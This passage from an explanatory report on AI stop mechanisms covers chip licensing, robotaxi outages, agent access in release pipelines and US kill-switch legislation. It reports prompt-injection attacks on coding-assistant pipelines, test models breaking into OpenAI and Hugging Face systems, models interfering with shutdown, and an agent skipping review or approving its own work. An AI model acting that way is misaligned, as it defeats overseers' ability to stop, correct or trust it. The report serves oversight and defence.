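NVIDIA opposes off-switches altogether. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that they "create single points of failure" and would help hackers. NVIDIA's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres, so somebody who gained control of a switch shared by all of them could do damage far beyond AI. The company cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also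 rejects any comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses that feature.

NVIDIA had a commercial reason to say this. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published the post after a Chinese regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. The objection is still serious. It applies most strongly to a secret switch controlled by one party, which is not what Petrie proposes. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue licences, and giving different batches of chips different keys so that one stolen key would affect only some of them.

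But those measures don't remove the danger. Petrie would wire the issuer's public keys permanently into the circuits, so nobody could change them later, including the rightful issuer. A software fleet can recover from a stolen key by accepting a new root file, whereas these chips would keep accepting the thief's licences. If the issuer lost every copy of its keys, the chips would stop for good once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

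A chip licence also cannot stop one model without stopping everything else on the chip, including other customers' work. An operator that wants to stop its own model on machines it controls can use expiring permissions in software today, without waiting for new chips.

### What a machine does when it stops

A genuine stop command that arrives on time can still cause harm if the machine stops in the wrong way. Driverless taxis had this problem during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, although the trouble began before anyone had told them to stop. A fire at a substation left nearly a third of the city without electricity, and many traffic lights went dark.

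Waymo had programmed its taxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked the company's remote staff for confirmation before crossing, and waited until somebody answered. In effect, the car needed permission to continue, so a shortage of staff could keep it stopped just as a refusal would.

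Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the lights began to fail around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose well above their usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

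Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 times that people had to retrieve a car, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is probably the number of stops, not cars.

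A small share of bad stops was enough to do harm. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that the head of the city's emergency management department complained at a hearing the following March that police and firefighters were "becoming a default roadside assistance".

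Waymo says its confirmation rule dated from its early days and had worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage, requests can arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose ten workers each answer two requests a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but if 30 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait half an hour for an answer. Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote workers it has for each car. It has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that a whole area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests.

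Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. More remote staff would not have helped a car that had lost its connection. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who wants rules on how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

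When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it should reach a state engineers call a minimal risk condition. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a lower limit, so that a car can't meet it merely by pausing in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't. Smith also noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator's software treats every car separately.

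Three months later, a large part of a robotaxi fleet stalled in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 PM on 31 March 2026 that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stalled, Reuters (2026) reports. Police said nobody was injured, but Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars.

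One passenger told Wang's news site that the car had stopped on an elevated ring road and that a 20-minute journey had taken almost two hours. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The passenger could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic.

Police suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thinks the cars more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software, and says they should ideally have pulled over. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggest that a communication or software fault triggered a "safe stop" whose designers may not have planned for a mass failure. If they are right, this resembles Facebook's outage, in which a sensible response to a single fault did great damage when every site responded that way at once. A few weeks later, according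 to Gioino, China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide.

Operators can sometimes stop a service before its machines get into trouble. When a storm flooded streets around San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo had already reduced its fleet, and it paused the service at around 11 AM (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several robotaxis still got stuck and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The same week, California banned Waymo from its freeways after cars had driven into construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It could do this without stopping its other rides, which is a good reason to give separate functions separate stop commands.

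A hosted model has similar choices. It can do less, for example by answering questions but no longer using tools. It can also hand its work to an older model or to people, or halt. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer's files may leave some in each place, so the stop command could have one setting that lets the agent finish its current step and another that stops it immediately, for cases where that step may be harmful.

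A backup model needs enough capacity to take over. If all 12,000 copies of the current model stop and an older model has 3,000 copies ready, the older model can serve only about a quarter of the usual requests. Without a rule for who is served first, a hospital will wait in the same queue as people asking for recipes. The backup must also be free of the fault that prompted the stop, which is doubtful if both models use the same filter or tools.

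For the warehouse robots, the company might choose the following responses.

| Event | What the robot does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the button on the robot | Halts immediately | That person can probably see the danger |
| An urgent stop command arrives | Brakes, lowers its load and halts | Moving on may be dangerous |
| An ordinary stop command arrives | Drives slowly to a parking bay | A robot in an aisle is an obstacle |
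| Its permission runs out | Drives slowly to a parking bay | The cause may be only a network fault |

The last row involves a compromise because a robot that has lost contact can't tell whether the company has refused to renew its permission or the renewal service has broken down, so it must respond the same way to both. If new weights have made the robots dangerous to people nearby, driving to a parking bay is the wrong response. The company could leave that drive to a simpler program that doesn't use the model's weights, follows a fixed route and stops if anything is in the way.

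A warehouse also needs enough parking bays for all its robots at once. Forty bays may be enough for 200 robots on a normal day, when only a few park at a time, but if all 200 permissions expire together, 160 robots will stop in the aisles.

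## Limit what AI agents can do in the release pipeline

An ordinary program plays no part in making its own updates. AI companies are losing this separation because their models now help write, test and review the updates that replace them. An agent in the release pipeline may even be a copy of the model the company wants to change or stop.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, which does not define a contribution or give the share of code that reaches users without human changes. Claude also helps process training data and run evaluations and safety audits. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO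 says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Keegan, of Sherwood News, quotes the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that all of it is "approved by engineers". *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) does not give the share of OpenAI's code written by AI, but its title suggests that few people there still work without an agent.

People who approve new weights rely on code, data and test results that a model may now have partly produced. They also have far more to read. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the average engineer's daily code in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500, and a colleague who reads 400 lines an hour would need more than 11 hours to review them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied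 718 firms and found that coding agents created a bottleneck in review, with reviews taking longer and a larger share of changes needing revision.

### Two releases that nobody approved

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, an outsider got harmful instructions into an official release, version 1.84.0. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traces the incident to an access token with overly broad permissions in the build service's settings. The outsider used the token to add code to the product's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025), the instructions were meant to delete users' files and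 cloud resources.

The code reached users, but a syntax error kept it from running, so it changed nothing on their systems. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the version and released a clean one. It also told customers to remove 1.84.0, because existing installations still contained the harmful code.

Customers escaped harm because the attacker made a mistake. A build has to read source code but rarely needs to change it, so a read-only token would probably have blocked this route. Enforcing two-person approval in the repository could also have kept the instructions out. Build provenance would not have helped, because the build was genuine.

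In a 2026 case, the weak point was an AI agent that Cline, another coding assistant, had used to sort incoming problem reports. Outsiders could mislead the agent through the text of a report. A security researcher, whose account the AI Incident Database lists, confirmed this weakness on a copy of the project. According to *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*, Cline had removed the workflow but had not revoked its credential for publishing on npm, the registry that also distributed TanStack.

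On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the version was available for about eight hours. Cline revoked the credential and switched to a publishing method that gives each release run its own short-lived credential.

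An agent can also do damage without being misled by an outsider. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under test compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. In researchers' tests, some models have also interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. An agent that has no access to a signing key can't misuse it for any reason, so a company doesn't have to predict which of these problems it will face.

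### Keys, credentials and stop controls

The most important rule, already part of SLSA's build level 3, is that build steps can't access the signing secret. This rule covers an agent that runs commands during a build, because the agent is a build step. The robot company should keep its release keys away from agents too. An agent can compress the new weights and fill in the release request, while the signing devices stay offline with the people who approve the request.

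An agent still needs some credentials, and each should cover one task and expire soon afterwards. Suppose the robot company publishes one release a week and the job takes 15 minutes. A credential issued only for that job is valid for about 0.15% of the week, and a thief who finds it the next day can't use it. Expiry also helps when staff forget to revoke a credential, as they did at Cline. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work in August 2026. If each had a permanent credential and staff forgot to revoke one in a thousand, 30 would still work.

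Short-lived credentials don't stop an intruder who is inside the release process while the credentials are valid, as TanStack's attackers were, so the company still has to keep outsiders' text and code away from any job that can publish. For example, the agent that reads customers' complaints about the robots should not have permission to change the source code or start a release.

Each agent also needs its own account. SLSA recommends that a source control system attribute every action to an authenticated identity. If an agent uses an engineer's login, the record will attribute the agent's work to the engineer, who may never have read it, and the company can't revoke the agent's access without locking out the engineer.

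An agent may ignore these limits if they appear only in its instructions. The developer of *twoperson*, a small tool for coding agents, instructed one agent to write code and another to review it. When left alone for a few hours, the writing agent sometimes skipped the review or approved its own work. The tool now enforces the rule in software, so the writing agent can't record a change as shipped until a reviewer has entered a verdict on that exact version. This is one developer's experience, but the same remedy would have protected Grok's system prompt from an employee.

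Requiring a person to approve each release also limits the agent, though people tend to approve more freely as they get used to an agent. According to CFA UK, a British investment professionals' body, Anthropic's data on its coding agent show that new users let it proceed without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still paying attention. Supervising by interruption is reasonable for a draft, which the engineer can correct later. It works badly for a release, because thousands of robots may have the new weights by the time somebody interrupts.

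Staff should be able to stop an agent by ending its process, revoking its credentials or disconnecting its machine, without the agent's cooperation and from an account it can't use. After the July incident, OpenAI began building more isolated test environments and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule can cause some unnecessary pauses, but it is sensible for research runs because pausing one does little harm to anyone outside the company.

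OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. An automatic monitor could act within seconds, but if the monitor is itself a model, the company has given a model access to a stop control. The danger is much smaller if the monitor can pause only the agent it is watching and can't restart it.

Agents without access to the stop button can still affect whether it works if they write the code behind it. At a company where models write 90% of the code, they may well have written the programs that receive the stop command, check its signature and list the approvers. The robot company could keep these programs in a separate repository, where agents may suggest changes but only people can accept them. It should also keep the programs short enough for people to read in full.

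| Part of the pipeline | What an agent may do | What only people may do |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Write and comment on changes | Approve changes to protected code |
| Build | Start a build from approved source | Change the build platform or its signing secret |
| Evaluation | Run the tests and summarise the results | Change the pass marks |
| Release | Prepare the request; halt a staged release | Approve, sign, or resume after a halt |
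| Emergency stop | Raise an alarm | Stop or restart the fleet; change the approvers |

This scheme lets an agent halt a staged release because robots that have not updated keep their old weights. An agent that raised false alarms could still delay an urgent patch, so people need to be able to overrule it quickly.

### A model as the second approver

Under SLSA's source level 4, a model can't serve as the second party in a two-party review, though a company may want one to if people can't read everything. The level requires two trusted people, whom SLSA defines as humans, and automation can count only as a trusted robot.

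The wording still lets an engineer who asks an agent for a change and uploads the result count as one of the two people, even if that engineer has barely read it. For sensitive code, the company can instead use the two-reviewer option, in which neither reviewer requested the change.

The other gap is the standing exception for trusted robots, which could let an agent merge its own work without review. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and code that no one person can influence alone. A model's code may meet this test, but its behaviour depends on its system prompt and the text it reads, and a single outsider could mislead Cline's agent. Exempting such an agent would defeat the purpose of the rule.

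The American nuclear rule likewise requires two people, so a model doesn't qualify under its wording. But the rule also requires detecting wrong steps, and a model might do that better than a manager who approves every request from a phone. The argument for AI reviewers is based on this ability and their speed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can merge. In a retrospective test, such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds to human review. But the other two thirds would still have got through, and disguised changes are harder to catch than honest mistakes.

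Even a mediocre AI reviewer can be useful if it reads every change. Suppose the robot company's agents propose 200 changes a day, and its staff have time to read 40 carefully. If staff choose those 40 at random and catch 60% of the serious faults in them, they catch 12% of all serious faults. An AI reviewer that reads all 200 changes but catches only a third of the serious faults still catches almost three times as many as the staff.

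Problems arise when one copy of a model reviews another copy's work. *Threats and mitigations*, an early list from the SLSA project, includes the case of a person who proposes a change from one account and approves it from another. Two copies of a model using different accounts are not much more independent than one person using two. They have the same weights, so they are likely to overlook many of the same faults, and wording that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

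Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Let *c* be the share of harmful changes that fool both reviewers because of a fault they share, and *q* the chance that either one misses any other harmful change. If those remaining misses are independent, then

P(both miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*²

Suppose a model misses 20% of harmful changes when it reviews alone, and three quarters of those misses come from faults that every copy shares. Then *c* is 0.15 and *q* is about 0.059. The table compares a second copy of the model with other choices of second reviewer.

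| Second reviewer (illustrative) | Harmful changes that get past both |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Another copy of the same model | 15.3% |
| Another developer's model, equally good, with *c* at 0.05 | 7.4% |
| An equally good person with independent misses | 4% |
| A person who skims and misses 80% | 16% |

More copies of the same model hardly help, since the result can never fall below 15%. A model from another developer helps more, but the company then has to show its code to an outside supplier, perhaps a competitor. As the last row shows, a person who skims the change contributes about as little as a second copy of the model, so a company gains almost nothing from requiring human approval when nobody has time to read the change.

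A careful person still has an advantage that the table leaves out. The company can question, discipline or dismiss an employee who approves a malicious change, which deters some people from doing so. It can't hold a model accountable in this way. If a model approves a harmful release, the company has to turn to whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions, and that person may never have seen the change.

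Having two people review each of the robot company's 200 daily changes would take 400 careful readings, and its staff can manage 40. Two-party review also had critics before AI agents made reviewing harder, and SLSA (2025) called it controversial within its own community. The company could have a model review every change and also require two human reviewers for changes to the release and stop software. If there are five such changes a day, they would take ten of the 40 readings. Staff could spend the other 30 on a random sample of the remaining changes, which would also show how often the AI reviewer misses something.

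## Settle who may order a stop

Any one of five named employees can stop the robot company's fleet. A regulator, a court or someone else outside the company may eventually order them to do so. They would then have to work out whether the order is genuine, whether the law obliges them to obey, and how much of the fleet it covers. Anthropic had to answer such questions on a Friday evening in June 2026.

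### A stop by letter

A letter from the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under these rules, the department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect and without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. In June, it enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time.

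Export controls were an awkward fit because they have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, which is how Anthropic's customers use its models, without ever receiving the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to such use, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. The government could argue that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. But that argument supports a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters fail to block those answers.

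The two sides disagreed about the filters. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a court fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Outsiders could not judge whether the order was a sensible precaution or a punishment, because the letter was secret and the government had published no standard to compare it with.

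Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says it took 18 days for the public to regain access to Fable 5. Rasser criticizes the United States for having no trusted process for assessing a model's security risks and no set of proportionate remedies. The think tank CEPA adds that the shutdown hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now stop an American model every time a vulnerability surfaces, whoever reports it. All software has vulnerabilities, so officials could always justify a stop if any vulnerability were sufficient grounds.

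Some Europeans saw the order as a weapon that could be used against them. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis replies that nobody should read it as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. That is plausible, especially since the order went through an American company's staff and also cut off American customers. But a foreign hospital that relies on the model would lose access whatever the officials intended.

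### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Six weeks after the letter, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government a more direct power. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says that no current rule requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of stopping them, and that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" instead. A clear law could also restrain officials, because a company could challenge in court any order that didn't comply with it.

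The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make the Department of Homeland Security write rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers
- end users' access to the model
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
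- shut the model down

The department would also have to consider a graduated framework of measures for cases with evidence of a credible risk. The measures include slowing the model down, reducing its computing power, disabling a capability, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. This matches CSET's advice to use the least disruptive action that works. But the department need only consider such a framework, so the final rules could leave it out. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

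The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a new model because it earned nothing the year before. The department could avoid this by treating successive models as one technology. It would also have to update the definitions annually.

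Only four kinds of "covered incident" would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue an order:

| Covered incident | Is there a minimum level of harm? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
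| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No |

Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. Before issuing an order, the Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could require any of the four actions that companies must be able to carry out.

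| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The company preserves the weights and operating data, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order |
| After the confirmation | The department verifies this by audit, remote data, inspection or other forensic review |
| Within 48 hours of the order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must keep obeying |
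| Within five days of that request | The Secretary decides; silence counts as a refusal |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it |

Preserving the weights is a good rule because it keeps the stop reversible, and the operating data will help investigators find out what went wrong. Requiring confirmation and then verifying it guards against a failed stop, including one that the company falsely reports as successful. The protection against a false stop is weaker. A company that asks for reconsideration at the last moment could wait a week for an answer from the same office that issued the order. It could go to court sooner, but the bill sets no deadline for the judges. The bill also sets no expiry date for the order and no test for lifting it.

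Fines can reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A system that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be almost 15 times that. But a system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in over $20 million a day, so its owner could pay the fine and still have money left. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to sue, which would take longer.

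The bill also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late form, but it could also excuse a company whose stop command failed during an emergency, if the company repaired the command within that time.

### A switch with no lock

The bill sets no rule for authenticating an order. A company that received one by email would have to decide for itself whether the Secretary had sent it, while facing a possible fine of $20 million a day. The bill also does not require any protection for the shutdown mechanism, such as approval by a second person or a separate network route. It treats interference with a lawful shutdown as a covered incident but does not mention forged shutdowns. If an intruder halted a model with its operator's own tools, much as Stryker's attackers wiped its devices, the bill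 would not require the company to report it.

The department could fill these gaps in its rules. It would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, but these are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, three months after the deadline for the mandatory rules. Companies might therefore have to build the mechanism before seeing any official advice on how to build it well.

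Opponents have gone further and called the switch itself the danger. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributes the bill to science-fiction fears. In its opening scenario, an AI system attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking its operators out. A legal duty to have a switch would not help those operators if the switch depended on the same passwords.

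Operators of hosted models can already shut them down, so requiring them to keep that ability adds little to the real risk of someone hijacking it. Anthropic disabled two models for everyone within hours of receiving the letter, though no law required it to have that ability. A new official channel that everyone knows companies must obey adds more risk, because an impostor could imitate it.

### Who, what and when

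*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warns that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off, and when it is justified. The House bill partly answers each question.

It gives the decision to one cabinet member. The Secretary must consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement, so the order requires only one person's approval, which falls short of two-person integrity. That is defensible for an urgent, reversible stop, but it would be safer if the order lapsed after, say, 48 hours unless a second official from another department confirmed it in writing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote days before the June letter that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessors find unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary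 decisions, and requiring a second official would provide a little of that protection.

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but make the company responsible for using it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Politicians would not control the switch, but the company loses money for every hour that its model is off, which gives it a reason to wait. Officials bear none of that cost and may gain politically from acting fast. Giving officials the power to order a stop therefore tends to reduce failed stops and increase false ones, compared with leaving the decision to the company.

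The bill's requirement that action be proportionate improves on the June letter, which cut off every customer because Anthropic could not reliably sort them by nationality. But a company can carry out a proportionate order only if it has built the means to do so. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, also worries about the reach of such laws, and objected to Kennedy's bill by asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue tests would exempt most makers of such software, but any software that runs on a covered model would still stop working when the model is shut down.

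The bill makes the Secretary wait too long to act, because the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, even if there is good evidence that one is coming. It also makes orders too easy to justify, because its definition of loss of control has no threshold for harm. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o might qualify, because the model arguably pursued users' approval in a way that the company had not intended. The requirement for proportionate action should prevent a nationwide shutdown over sycophancy, but a hostile official could still use the definition as a pretext to act.

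The bill might not cover the two events its sponsors cite. One was the July incident in which models under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a structured test of a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The department could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the models reached another company, but the bill might still not apply to an unreleased model. In the other event, in June, a tester found the weakness, on Anthropic's account, and neither side described deaths or damage. Even with the bill in force, an official who thought Fable 5 dangerous might still have had to use export law.

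### Rival and unfinished proposals

The House bill had not left the Homeland Security Committee by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the end of the year. In the Senate, Kennedy tried on 16 September to advance the Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent, and Paul blocked it. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, calls this the latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley wanted a safety bill. Senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none of the proposals was moving.

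California may act first. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on independent oversight of AI companies and a possible kill switch. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four advisers who will help the state prepare recommendations: Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The September announcement describes proposals to place independent assessors inside AI companies and to require an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models as under consideration. It does not say who would operate the shutoff. Goldman says the order addresses whether a model can be "reliably shut down", which is more useful to know than whether it has a switch.

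A state rule could also conflict with a federal one. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors published a summary of a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, but the revised text had not been published by the end of that month. An operator could face federal and state officials who disagree about whether its model may run, and should ask its lawyers about that possibility in advance.

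In September, the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch that would have included powers to shut down data centres. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports the objection that superintelligent systems created in the United States would overwhelm a country even if it had such a switch. British officials couldn't stop copies in American data centres. But the objection is about who builds the most powerful systems, and it doesn't show that the powers would be useless. If a model in a British data centre were helping someone attack a British hospital, being able to shut down that data centre would matter a great deal.

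Power over data centres is also hard to use. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped system's electricity at short notice. If private firms refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. The researchers also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it. The House bill goes further by requiring a working shutdown capability and verification, but it still depends on the company being willing to use that capability.

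### When the maker keeps control

Outsiders other than governments can also stop a machine. In 2022 Russian forces took farm equipment worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of it to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, but reportedly could not start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. Few people objected to using the lock against looters, but farmers who own similar machines have to trust that nobody will use it against them in a payment dispute or under government pressure.

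In 2022, several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them for a regional railway. The workshop hired security researchers from the group Dragon Sector. In December 2023 they reported finding code in the trains' software that disabled a train after it had spent a certain time at particular coordinates, some of which matched the locations of independent repair workshops. Newag denies programming any deliberate faults. It suggested that someone else might have tampered with the software, and it sued the researchers and the workshop.

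If the researchers are right, the condition for stopping was already in the software, so nobody had to send a stop command and a record of every command would have shown nothing unusual. To protect against this, customers need someone to examine the software for conditions that can halt the machine. Provenance records could also have narrowed the argument over who was responsible by showing whether the disputed code was in the version that left the factory.

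In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mine, where outside signals could not reach them. Ruter found that Yutong, the Chinese manufacturer of one bus, had remote access to it for updates and diagnostics, and that this access included the systems that control the battery and power supply. Yutong could therefore in principle stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, from the Dutch company VDL, could not receive updates over the air. Ruter did not accuse Yutong of stopping a bus, and Yutong says it obeys the law wherever its vehicles operate.

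A buyer who asks only whether a bus has a kill switch could easily overlook remote update access, which can serve as one. Ruter planned stricter purchasing requirements and a way to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached the bus. The robot company's customers might want the same. But a customer who can delay an update can also delay an emergency stop, so the two would need separate treatment. The customer could hold ordinary updates for a day to inspect them and let signed stop commands through immediately. It could also keep its own way to restart the robots in a reduced mode if it thinks a stop command was misused.

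### How to receive an order

A company can settle most of this before an order arrives, whatever the law eventually requires. The table compares the House bill with what a careful operator might want.

| To settle in advance | What the House bill provides | What the operator could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred; nothing requires written reasons for the company | A written order that names the incident, the model and the functions to stop |
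| Officers | One Secretary, who consults two other officials | A list of the people who may issue orders and their deputies |
| Genuineness | No rule | A call back to a number agreed beforehand |
| Record | A report to Congress, with no deadline | A log that the ordering party cannot alter |
| Notice to users | Required "to the extent practicable" | Notices written in advance, and a date on which officials will review the order |

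When an order gives its grounds in writing, the company can check the facts as well as the sender. If an order says that the model is attacking a water company, the on-call lead can look for signs of an attack and, if there are any, stop the model on the company's own authority. It then matters much less whether the order was genuine. Orders are harder to handle when the company wouldn't have stopped the model without the order, as in June.

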